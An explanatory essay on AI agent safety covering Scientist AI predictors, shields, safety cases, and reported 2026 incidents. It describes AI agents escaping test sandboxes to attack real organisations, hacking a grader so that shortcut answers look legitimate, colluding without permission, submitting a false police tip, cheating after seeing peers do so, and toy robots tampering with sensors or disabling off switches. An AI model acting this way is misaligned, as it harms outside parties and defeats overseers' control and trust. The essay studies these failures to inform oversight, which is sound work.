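The mentors have to be safe, and a careless one can set a bad precedent. The agent is guaranteed not to be the first to cover the sensor, but that no longer helps once a mentor has covered it to dust around it. The agent's earlier actions may also lead to a situation that is new to the mentor who takes over. Finally, the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may avoid harmless achievements beyond its mentors' abilities.

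The agent is also incomputable, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. A simpler form of pessimism is already practical for language models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies it to best-of-n selection by lowering the scores of responses whose reward estimates are uncertain. This targets responses that score well only because they are unlike the reward model's training data, but it has none of the Golden Handcuffs guarantees.

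Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that their agent might still build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

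## Predictors that have no goals of their own

Quantilisers and Golden Handcuffs restrain an agent that still pursues an objective. Another approach is to build a system that only forecasts what would happen and leaves the choice of action to something else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It would form theories that explain its data and answer questions with probabilities, much as a weather model can forecast a flood without aiming to cause or prevent it.

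The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build a system called Scientist AI. The proposal treats agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, with three parts: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but removes the goal-directedness. LawZero's *Research*, an overview of the project, also describes limiting the affordances. The system is intended to help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and make research on more capable AI safer.

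A predictor with no goals of its own still has to predict agents. It can forecast that a fraudster will lie, because the lie is an event like any other. It would be an agent itself only if the effects of its answers influenced which answers it gave.

### Training a disinterested predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned the proposal into a formal argument. Its predictor, Q, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

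The first step is to record what people said separately from what is true. Measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven theorems enter the training data as facts. Everything else enters as a record that somebody said it, with its source and date. For example, the data would record as true that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards, but not that the Earth is doing so. For every recorded claim, a component called the Explainer must propose "the claim is true" as one possible explanation, and Q learns to assign that explanation a probability too.

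The second step is to train Q towards a Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where y is the statement, x the context and Dₙ the fixed dataset. The prior P₀ covers all the causal models of the world that the system can express, and might favour short ones, as AIXI does. The training loss is zero only when Q matches Pₙ on every question.

Suppose a vacuum cleaner is equally likely to be good or bad. Honest reviewers praise 90% of good ones and 20% of bad ones, so one honest favourable review raises the probability that it's good to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. A paid reviewer praises everything, so a paid review leaves the probability at 50%, just as a covered sensor gives the cleaning robot no information about the floor. A system that imitated reviews would learn to praise the vacuum cleaner whether the favourable reviews were honest or paid.

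The third step, consequence-invariance, keeps the effects of released answers from influencing training. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if a system forecasts 5%, but 99% if it forecasts 99%, because savers rush to withdraw their money. Both forecasts are correct once released, but the average squared error is 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.048 for the first and 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.010 for the second. Training on the accuracy of released forecasts would favour causing the bank run, because the run makes the outcome easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues' predictor trains only on records collected beforehand. Developers also can't choose between versions of it by how well their released answers turned out.

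The formal version of this rule uses symmetry. If two futures are indistinguishable under the prior, swapping them must not change how training proceeds. In one example, a number moves left or right at random, with odds that depend partly on the released forecast. If the predictor itself had this symmetry, it couldn't push the number towards +5 from every starting point, because it would have to push equally hard towards −5 from the mirror-image points. It could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image.

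The last step is a guardrail. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. Q estimates a 55% chance that it would. Before releasing that answer, the surrounding program checks how likely a designated harm is if it releases the answer and if it doesn't. Releasing it carries a 30% chance of harm, so the program withholds it.

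The formal rule withholds any answer that raises the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a set threshold or more. If the chance of harm would otherwise be 0.1%, an answer that raises it to 30% increases the log-odds by about 6.1.

### What the theorem bounds

A perfect copy of the posterior would have no agenda, but real training produces an imperfect one, which might understate harm in just the wrong places. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, deploying it raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit. They prove that at every step of training

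probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialised predictors can be sorted into bands with similar training loss, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. Training can multiply the share within a band by at most C. If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 0.1%.

The proof is only a few lines long because it just averages over the bands. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

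Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose a mental-health chatbot can do severe harm only if its guardrail misjudges 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. A neural network's errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same weights produce all its answers. If one flaw in how the network represents emotional dependence caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be close to 1%.

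C may be small because training never rewards harmful effects, and so does not directly favour dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if the same properties that make a predictor easy to train also make it understate certain harms. The CoinRun agents, for example, learned to run past the coin although their reward did not favour this.

In the bound, which predictors count as dangerous depends on the posterior, not the real world, so a hazard that the data don't reveal can go uncounted. Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable even with a perfect predictor, because small risks can add up. Suppose an outlet has a 0.1% chance of getting wet during a run, and each use of a damp mop adds about 0.15 percentage points. The first use raises the log-odds by about 0.9 and later uses by less, so a threshold of 1 allows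 them all, but after a hundred uses the chance is about 14%.

The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues exclude errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, and the safety of agents built around the predictor. They also exclude malicious queries and interactions between several predictors.

### Giving the cleaning robot a predictor

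Suppose the ten-step cleaning robot consults an accurate predictor, and a separate program chooses its actions. The predictor forecasts how each action will affect the floor and the sensor's reading. For example, it forecasts that covering the sensor will leave the floor dirty. These forecasts don't determine what the robot should do.

| Rule in the program | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Maximise expected "clean" readings | Covers the sensor, for 9 readings instead of 8 |
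| Maximise expected clean floors | Leaves the sensor open, but disables the off switch if the chance of a press after step 5 exceeds 20% |
| Maximise expected clean floors, and reject any action likely to disable the switch | Leaves the sensor and switch alone, but might lock its owner out of the room |

The program is now the agent, so the earlier problems of choosing a goal and accepting shutdown apply to it. An honest predictor makes the first rule more effective, because it correctly predicts that covering the sensor will score well under that rule.

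Separating the predictor from the rule still helps. An engineer can change the rule without retraining the predictor, as with a planner. The owner can ask whether a plan will leave the floor clean, and the predictor has no goal that would bias its answer in the plan's favour. The guardrail can also reject a harmful plan, provided somebody has specified the harm and a safe alternative exists. Doing nothing is usually safe for a system that answers questions, but a robot carrying a bucket downstairs may need a better fallback than stopping.

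The program can also undo some of the theorem's protection. Tian and colleagues found that planners exploit the errors in a learned world model, and a program that searches many plans for the best forecast would do the same to a predictor. The theorem leaves out scattered, unintended errors, but a search can pick out exactly the plans whose dangers the predictor misses, even if the predictor has no hidden goal.

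Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a program that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole, and fixed thresholds then determine whether the patch is installed. They also recommend safeguards outside the predictor, including limits on permissions, independent checks and human approval.

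The program that proposes actions can even be an ordinary, untrusted AI agent, in which case Scientist AI serves only as the agent's guardrail.

### Objections and replies

#### Forecasts that change the outcome

Keeping the bank's fate out of training doesn't determine which forecast to give, since forecasts of 5% and 99% would each prove accurate once given. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the surrounding program, which must follow a written and audited rule, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. That seems better than letting training settle it without anyone noticing, but the rule still chooses between outcomes, so somebody has to take responsibility for it.

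Sometimes no forecast stays accurate once people act on it. If an owner cleans the hall whenever the forecast chance of a dirty floor is above 50%, and otherwise leaves it dirty, every forecast will be badly wrong. The program can then release the least inaccurate forecast or release nothing. Another option, suggested in the 2025 proposal, is to forecast what would happen if the system had no effect on the world. This removes the incentive to steer events, but the forecast may be wrong once people read it.

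#### Goals picked up from human text

Language models also begin as predictors, but they predict the next piece of text. People wrote that text in pursuit of goals, and Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* argues that models reproduce those goals and that reward training is a second source of misbehaviour. Scientist AI records text as something people said, which is meant to make it explain their goals rather than adopt them. The design also doesn't start from a pretrained language model, to avoid inheriting those goals.

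Users could still build an agent from a predictor that has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues argue that an accurate predictor could still do ordinary next-word prediction if someone asked it which word a writer would put next. A short program could therefore repeatedly ask what a skilled hacker would type next, and type the answer. Together, the predictor and the program would be an agent, even though the predictor alone would only be predicting one. The paper's guarantees explicitly don't rule out such uses.

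A network might also contain a hidden process that gives sensible explanations while understating certain harms. Requiring explanations in plain language makes this harder, because Q must assign a probability to each statement and the training loss penalises inconsistencies. But Bengio and colleagues concede that they have only partly solved the problem of getting a model to reveal everything it represents internally. For the rest, they rely on the theorem's conclusion that coordinated errors are rare.

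#### Preparing the data

The paper specifies what the prepared data must look like but gives no complete algorithm for preparing them. This is a serious gap, because the arguments for accuracy and safety both depend on the preparation. Mistakes could easily occur with the cleaning robot, for example. Its sensor readings are measurements, so they enter the data as facts. If the preparation program writes "the floor is clean" instead of "the sensor read 'clean'", the predictor will learn that covering the sensor cleans the floor.

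Outside science and mathematics, most of the data would be claims, so the predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "people would say that X is true". Bengio and colleagues reply that one underlying fact can explain many claims, measurements and translations, so training should favour the intended meaning. They present this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases.

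#### Cost

Bengio and colleagues expect that a predictor could match a language model with the same data, network design and computing power, but nobody has shown this. Running the predictor may also take more computation. Each guarded answer takes at least three queries, one to produce the answer and two to estimate the risk of harm with and without releasing it. If each query averages over ten sets of explanations from the Explainer, each guarded answer takes at least thirty evaluations.

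Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that, under cryptographic assumptions, filters outside a language model can't always detect harmful prompts or outputs efficiently. They also ask why anyone would use an untrusted agent if its guardrail has to be equally capable. A company might do so because it already has the agent and needs the predictor only for the agent's riskier actions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) denies any trade-off between accuracy and safety, but even if that is right, the safer system could still be slower or more expensive.

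### What LawZero has built

By late November 2026, LawZero had published the theory but no test of a working predictor. The one experimental paper on its research page found that existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models could detect when researchers masked their internal activations or added noise to them. This ability might help a model recognise that it is in training.

*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that attaches to other companies' models, and it hadn't decided what its eventual product would be. That month LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products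 in 2027.

Bengio and colleagues propose testing the theorem's assumptions by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the search could miss dangerous predictors, so finding none wouldn't prove the claim.

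## What can be assured when such systems are deployed

Before a company puts an agent to use, somebody has to decide that it is safe enough. The evidence for that decision can take several forms:

- A proof establishes that a mathematical model of the system never breaks a stated rule, or breaks it with at most a certain probability.
- A tested failure rate records how often the system itself failed in trials.
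- A safety case is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step.

A proof covers every situation in the model, but the real system may differ from it. Testing the real system avoids that problem but covers only the situations tried. If a system never fails in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in similar conditions is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a failure. Remote Agent's timing fault did not appear in about 3,000 runs on Earth, which suggested a rate below 0.1%, yet it appeared in the first flight test.

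A safety case can combine proofs and tests. For the cleaning robot, the main claim might be that it won't damage its owner's home. That could depend on the claims that a shield blocks dangerous actions and that the shield's model matches the owner's kitchen. A reviewer can then see which of these two claims has weaker evidence.

### Assuring a reinforcement learner

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted an existing safety-case method for machine learning to reinforcement learning. They call the result AMLAS-RL and demonstrate it on a simulated delivery vehicle, which has to reach a destination while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones. The process has six stages:

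1. Scoping. The team sets requirements for the system. The vehicle must reach its destination before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.
2. Requirements. Engineers translate these into requirements for the learned part. The policy controls the whole vehicle, so here they stay the same.
3. Data. A reinforcement learner produces its own data by acting, so the team plans its training and testing instead of collecting a dataset. A separate verification team writes a test plan that the developers can't see.
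4. Learning. The developers choose a reward, train the policy and run their own tests.
5. Verification. The separate team looks for failures, especially in dangerous situations.
6. Deployment. The team tests the policy inside the complete system and logs its errors. The log has to cover sequences of states, because reward hacking may show only over many steps.

If the policy fails at any stage, the team returns to an earlier one.

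| Measure | Required | Developers' tests | General verification | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle met every requirement in general tests but missed two of them when it started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to stage 3.

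Even the passing results give less assurance than they appear to. With 500 trials, a success rate of 60.8% is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 65%. The limit on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the test result is an average, and many missions could have exceeded 20 steps even though the average was 15.5.

The last column comes from model checking, in which software calculates how often a formal model breaks a rule. The verification team reduced the vehicle's state to four quantities, including its remaining energy and its distance from the obstacle, and estimated the transition probabilities from 5,000 trials. The calculation covers every path through this simplified model, but any errors in the estimates carry over into the results.

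The rule itself can also be wrong. As printed, one of the paper's formulas requires the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions, because the labels for arriving and colliding are swapped. The printed reward formula subtracts a penalty that is already negative, so a collision would earn a reward of 10. Both are probably errors in the write-up, since the trained vehicle seldom collided. But a model checker cannot detect when a formula differs from what its author meant.

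### A shield, step by step

Imrie and colleagues suggest adding a shield if the vehicle keeps failing. The shield replaces a dangerous action with one known to be safe. We can build one for the cleaning robot. Suppose the robot's reward counts "clean" readings over ten steps, and the robot can use a wet mop that works 95% of the time but has a 5% chance of wetting an electrical outlet.

1. Write the rule. The chance of wetting the outlet during a run must be at most 10%.
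2. Model the hazard. Each wet mopping adds an independent 5% risk, and no other action adds any.
3. Calculate what the rule allows. The total risk is 5% after one wet mopping, 9.75% after two and 14.3% after three, so the limit is two.
4. Choose a replacement. Ordinary cleaning carries no risk to the outlet.
5. Check each action before the robot takes it. The shield allows the first two wet moppings and replaces any others with ordinary cleaning.

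Without the shield, the robot mops ten times, averages 9.5 "clean" readings and has a 40% chance of wetting the outlet. With the shield, it mops twice and cleans eight times, which lowers the average to 8.3 and the chance of wetting the outlet to 9.75%. The shield has to count past moppings. Each mopping carries a 5% risk, so a shield that checked only the next action would allow all ten.

A robot trained with this shield would learn to cover its sensor. Covering it earns 9, which is less than the robot could earn by mopping freely but more than the 8.3 it can earn by mopping with the shield. The designer can require the sensor to stay open, but parking against a white wall, where the sensor always reads "clean", also earns 9. Each rule removes one way of earning the reward, and the robot learns the best one left.

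The calculation also depends on the 5% figure being accurate. If a soaked mop actually has a 20% chance of wetting the outlet, two uses carry a 36% risk of wetting it at least once, even though the shield works as designed.

Shields in real systems must also account for delayed observations. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, an observation that is 0.3 seconds old places it 3 metres behind its actual position. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) extended shields to allow for such delays and tested them in a driving simulator. The thesis also develops shields that limit a self-parking car's probability of collision, using a model of how the car and a pedestrian move.

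### Checking plans and the software that runs them

A plan validator is a separate program that steps through a finished plan. At each step, it checks the action's preconditions, applies its effects and checks that the safety rules hold. After the last step, it checks whether the plan has reached the goal.

Suppose the off switch must work after every step and the planner returns "disable, clean". The first action's precondition holds because the switch works, but the action disables the switch, so the validator rejects the plan. A validator doesn't have to search for plans, so it can be much simpler than a planner and easier to get right. But if it uses the planner's description of the world, it will miss the same things the planner does. For example, if that description leaves out the outlet, the validator will accept a plan with ten rounds of wet mopping.

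Model checking can also cover the software that carries out a plan. Remote Agent's fault occurred only when a message arrived between two particular operations. Two processes of ten operations each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and each test run covers only one. A model checker can examine them all, but the computation required grows quickly with the size of the program. A program with 50 on/off variables has about 10¹⁵ possible states, so engineers usually have to check a simplified version, which may leave out the fault.

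### Active inference and AIXI

There is much less evidence on active inference. Walters and colleagues' gatekeepers controlled simulated cars, and AXIOM played arcade games. Both were tested only in simulation, so the results can't establish a failure rate for a machine working among people.

Engineers can prove some properties of a small active inference agent from its written preferences and model. They can show, for example, that a cleaning robot with a preferred probability of 0.9 for "clean" prefers an open sensor to a covered one. But the proof assumes that cleaning works 80% of the time. If worn brushes reduce this to 60% and the robot updates its model, the score for cleaning with an open sensor, where lower is better, rises from 0.044 to 0.311. The covered sensor still scores 0.105, so the robot now prefers it. Inspecting the robot's preferences again would not reveal the problem,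 because they have not changed.

Nobody can deploy AIXI, because no computer can run it. The theory helps identify which problems would remain if an agent learned and planned perfectly. AIXI would still tamper with its reward, for instance, so designers can't expect better learning alone to prevent tampering. Designs such as Golden Handcuffs show that a safety property is possible in principle, but a company that built an approximation would need a separate argument that the approximation keeps the property.

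### Language-model agents as mixtures

Most agents that companies now deploy are language models with tools. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model receives an observation and relevant memories, then proposes an action. If separate checks accept the action, the agent uses the tool and stores the result.

These agents combine parts from several formalisms:

| Part | Closest formalism | What people can check |
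|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text | Imitation of human writers | Behaviour in tests |
| Later training on solvable problems, tool use and human approval | Reinforcement learning | Rewards and behaviour in tests, but not directly which goal the model learned |
| A plan written in words | Planning | Whether the plan breaks a rule, but not whether the agent will follow it |
| Permissions and checks on tools | Shields | Whether a given command is allowed |

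No single formalism's guarantees cover the whole agent. Proofs about planners require a formal description of what each action does, and nobody has one for an action such as sending an email. Proofs about expected-utility agents apply only if the agent maximises a utility function. Convergence proofs in reinforcement learning assume far more exploration than a language model gets.

Guarantees can still cover individual parts of a system. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends a control at each stage of the loop, including formal checks on plans and shields on actions. A shield can guarantee that an agent never uses a forbidden command, but an allowed command may still be a bad idea.

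Lu and Bengio describe an Australian user who asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent removed the person at the front of the queue, and when the user objected, it couldn't restore the booking. Xu recommends stronger checks, such as human confirmation, for actions that are hard to reverse. Such a check might have caught the cancellation if its designers had classed cancelling a booking as hard to reverse.

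#### Arguments in place of proofs

Without a proof for the whole agent, developers have to rely on tests and arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is close to a safety case for the company's deployed models. It concludes that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models taking misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. An internal team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and agreed about the level of risk, but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence.

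Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) presents its argument in numbered claims. One concerns what the company's experience with earlier models and its training incentives would lead us to expect. Another is that tests found no dangerous, coherent goals. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes the new Claude Mythos Preview as the company's best-aligned model so far, although the model sometimes worked around obstacles.

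Events that summer showed how much such arguments depend on the tests behind them. In a September assessment of incidents involving Claude models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested the models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within its intended limits.

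### The incidents of 2026

Four of Anthropic's incidents took place during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of these cases but missed the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

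In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July, it used a police tip page to send Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide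 Tip* (2026).

OpenAI's case was much larger. In July, its agents got out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026) investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited METR back twice, the second time to fill gaps in the data. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

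The agents had found a shortcut to the test's answers but expected the grader to reject answers obtained that way. According to Lu and Bengio, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so they could make their results look legitimate. The grader checked only the answers, not how the agents got them. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but reasoned, "Peers doing it. We should continue." Vaid's agents also cheated far more often after seeing a teammate cheat.

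OpenAI staff had noticed some of the unauthorised communication in May but did not recognise the wider risk. A record of what agents do is therefore not enough, because somebody also has to understand it in time.

### Training or containment

Bengio attributes such behaviour to training models to imitate human text and to the reinforcement learning that follows. After training, a model continues to act as though it were still being rewarded. Bengio warns that the behaviour could become more severe as capabilities grow, because more capable models are better at searching for ways to reach their goals.

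Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun disagrees, calling the incidents "totally preventable" and blaming "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain agents during tests. In his view, the agents did exactly what people had asked.

Anthropic partly agrees with LeCun, since it believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. But poor isolation doesn't explain why the agents tried to do harm once they could. One way to find out is to test different models in the same environment. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This difference must come from the models. The newer models acted harmfully only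 after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not hold in the real world.

Another test keeps the model the same and makes its situation clearer. If the agents were only following poorly worded instructions, better information should stop them. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 kept attacking when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

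The UK AI Security Institute's tests come closest to separating the agent's behaviour from the question of containment, because the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. LeCun could fairly criticise the test as badly designed, since it gave an agent open access with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, but that wouldn't show that the agent did what people had asked.

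These comparisons show that the choice of model matters, but not that Bengio has identified the right cause. To test his explanation, researchers would need to save versions of one model before and after each stage of training and run them all in the same sealed environment. If harmful behaviour rose sharply during reinforcement learning, that would support Bengio's account of reward. If it was already common after pretraining, imitation would be the more likely source.

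The evidence is mixed. Anthropic looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing its task. It found examples during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it found no single root cause. But Højmark and colleagues found that o3 became more sensitive to its grader's preferences during reinforcement learning.

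The agents seem to have reached outsiders because containment was weak, and they probably attacked because of something in their training. Better sandboxes would prevent many incidents during tests, but an agent that books gym classes has to act outside a sandbox to be useful.

Monitoring can help there, depending on what the monitor reads. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's September assessment found that its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Lu and Bengio recommend monitors that receive copies of an agent's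 actions and network traffic through a one-way channel, without querying the agent or writing to any storage the agent can access.

### Rules about actions

A consequentialist objective scores only outcomes, but companies now add written rules that limit an agent's actions. The cleaning robot that counted clean floors disabled its off switch whenever the chance of someone pressing it exceeded 20%. A rule against touching the switch applies whatever that chance is, and however many clean floors the robot would lose by obeying.

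Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft places human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. If this ranking is strict, no amount of completed work can compensate for a loss of control. Such preferences violate the continuity axiom, so an ordinary utility function can't represent them.

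The draft also requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. The second requirement closely fits the OpenAI case, because the agent that cited its peers had also given the fact that the task was impossible as a reason to continue. Microsoft had not yet trained models on the draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases the guidance on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models must still stay within firm limits set by OpenAI, but the company dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. It argues that more capable models need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover.

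The false police tip shows why a list of rules may not be enough. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. A general commitment to honesty would have covered a made-up tip. Such a commitment is harder to test, though, because testers can check a log to see whether an agent submitted a form, but they have to use judgment to decide whether an action was honest.

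Unlike a shield, a written rule only influences a language model, through training or a prompt. The model may still break it, as Vaid's agents did when they cheated despite explicit instructions. Testers can measure how often a model breaks each rule and use the results in a safety case. If a rule is simple enough, a program outside the model can enforce it. For example, if Claude's browsing tool had been unable to submit forms, the tip would not have reached the police, whatever the model did.
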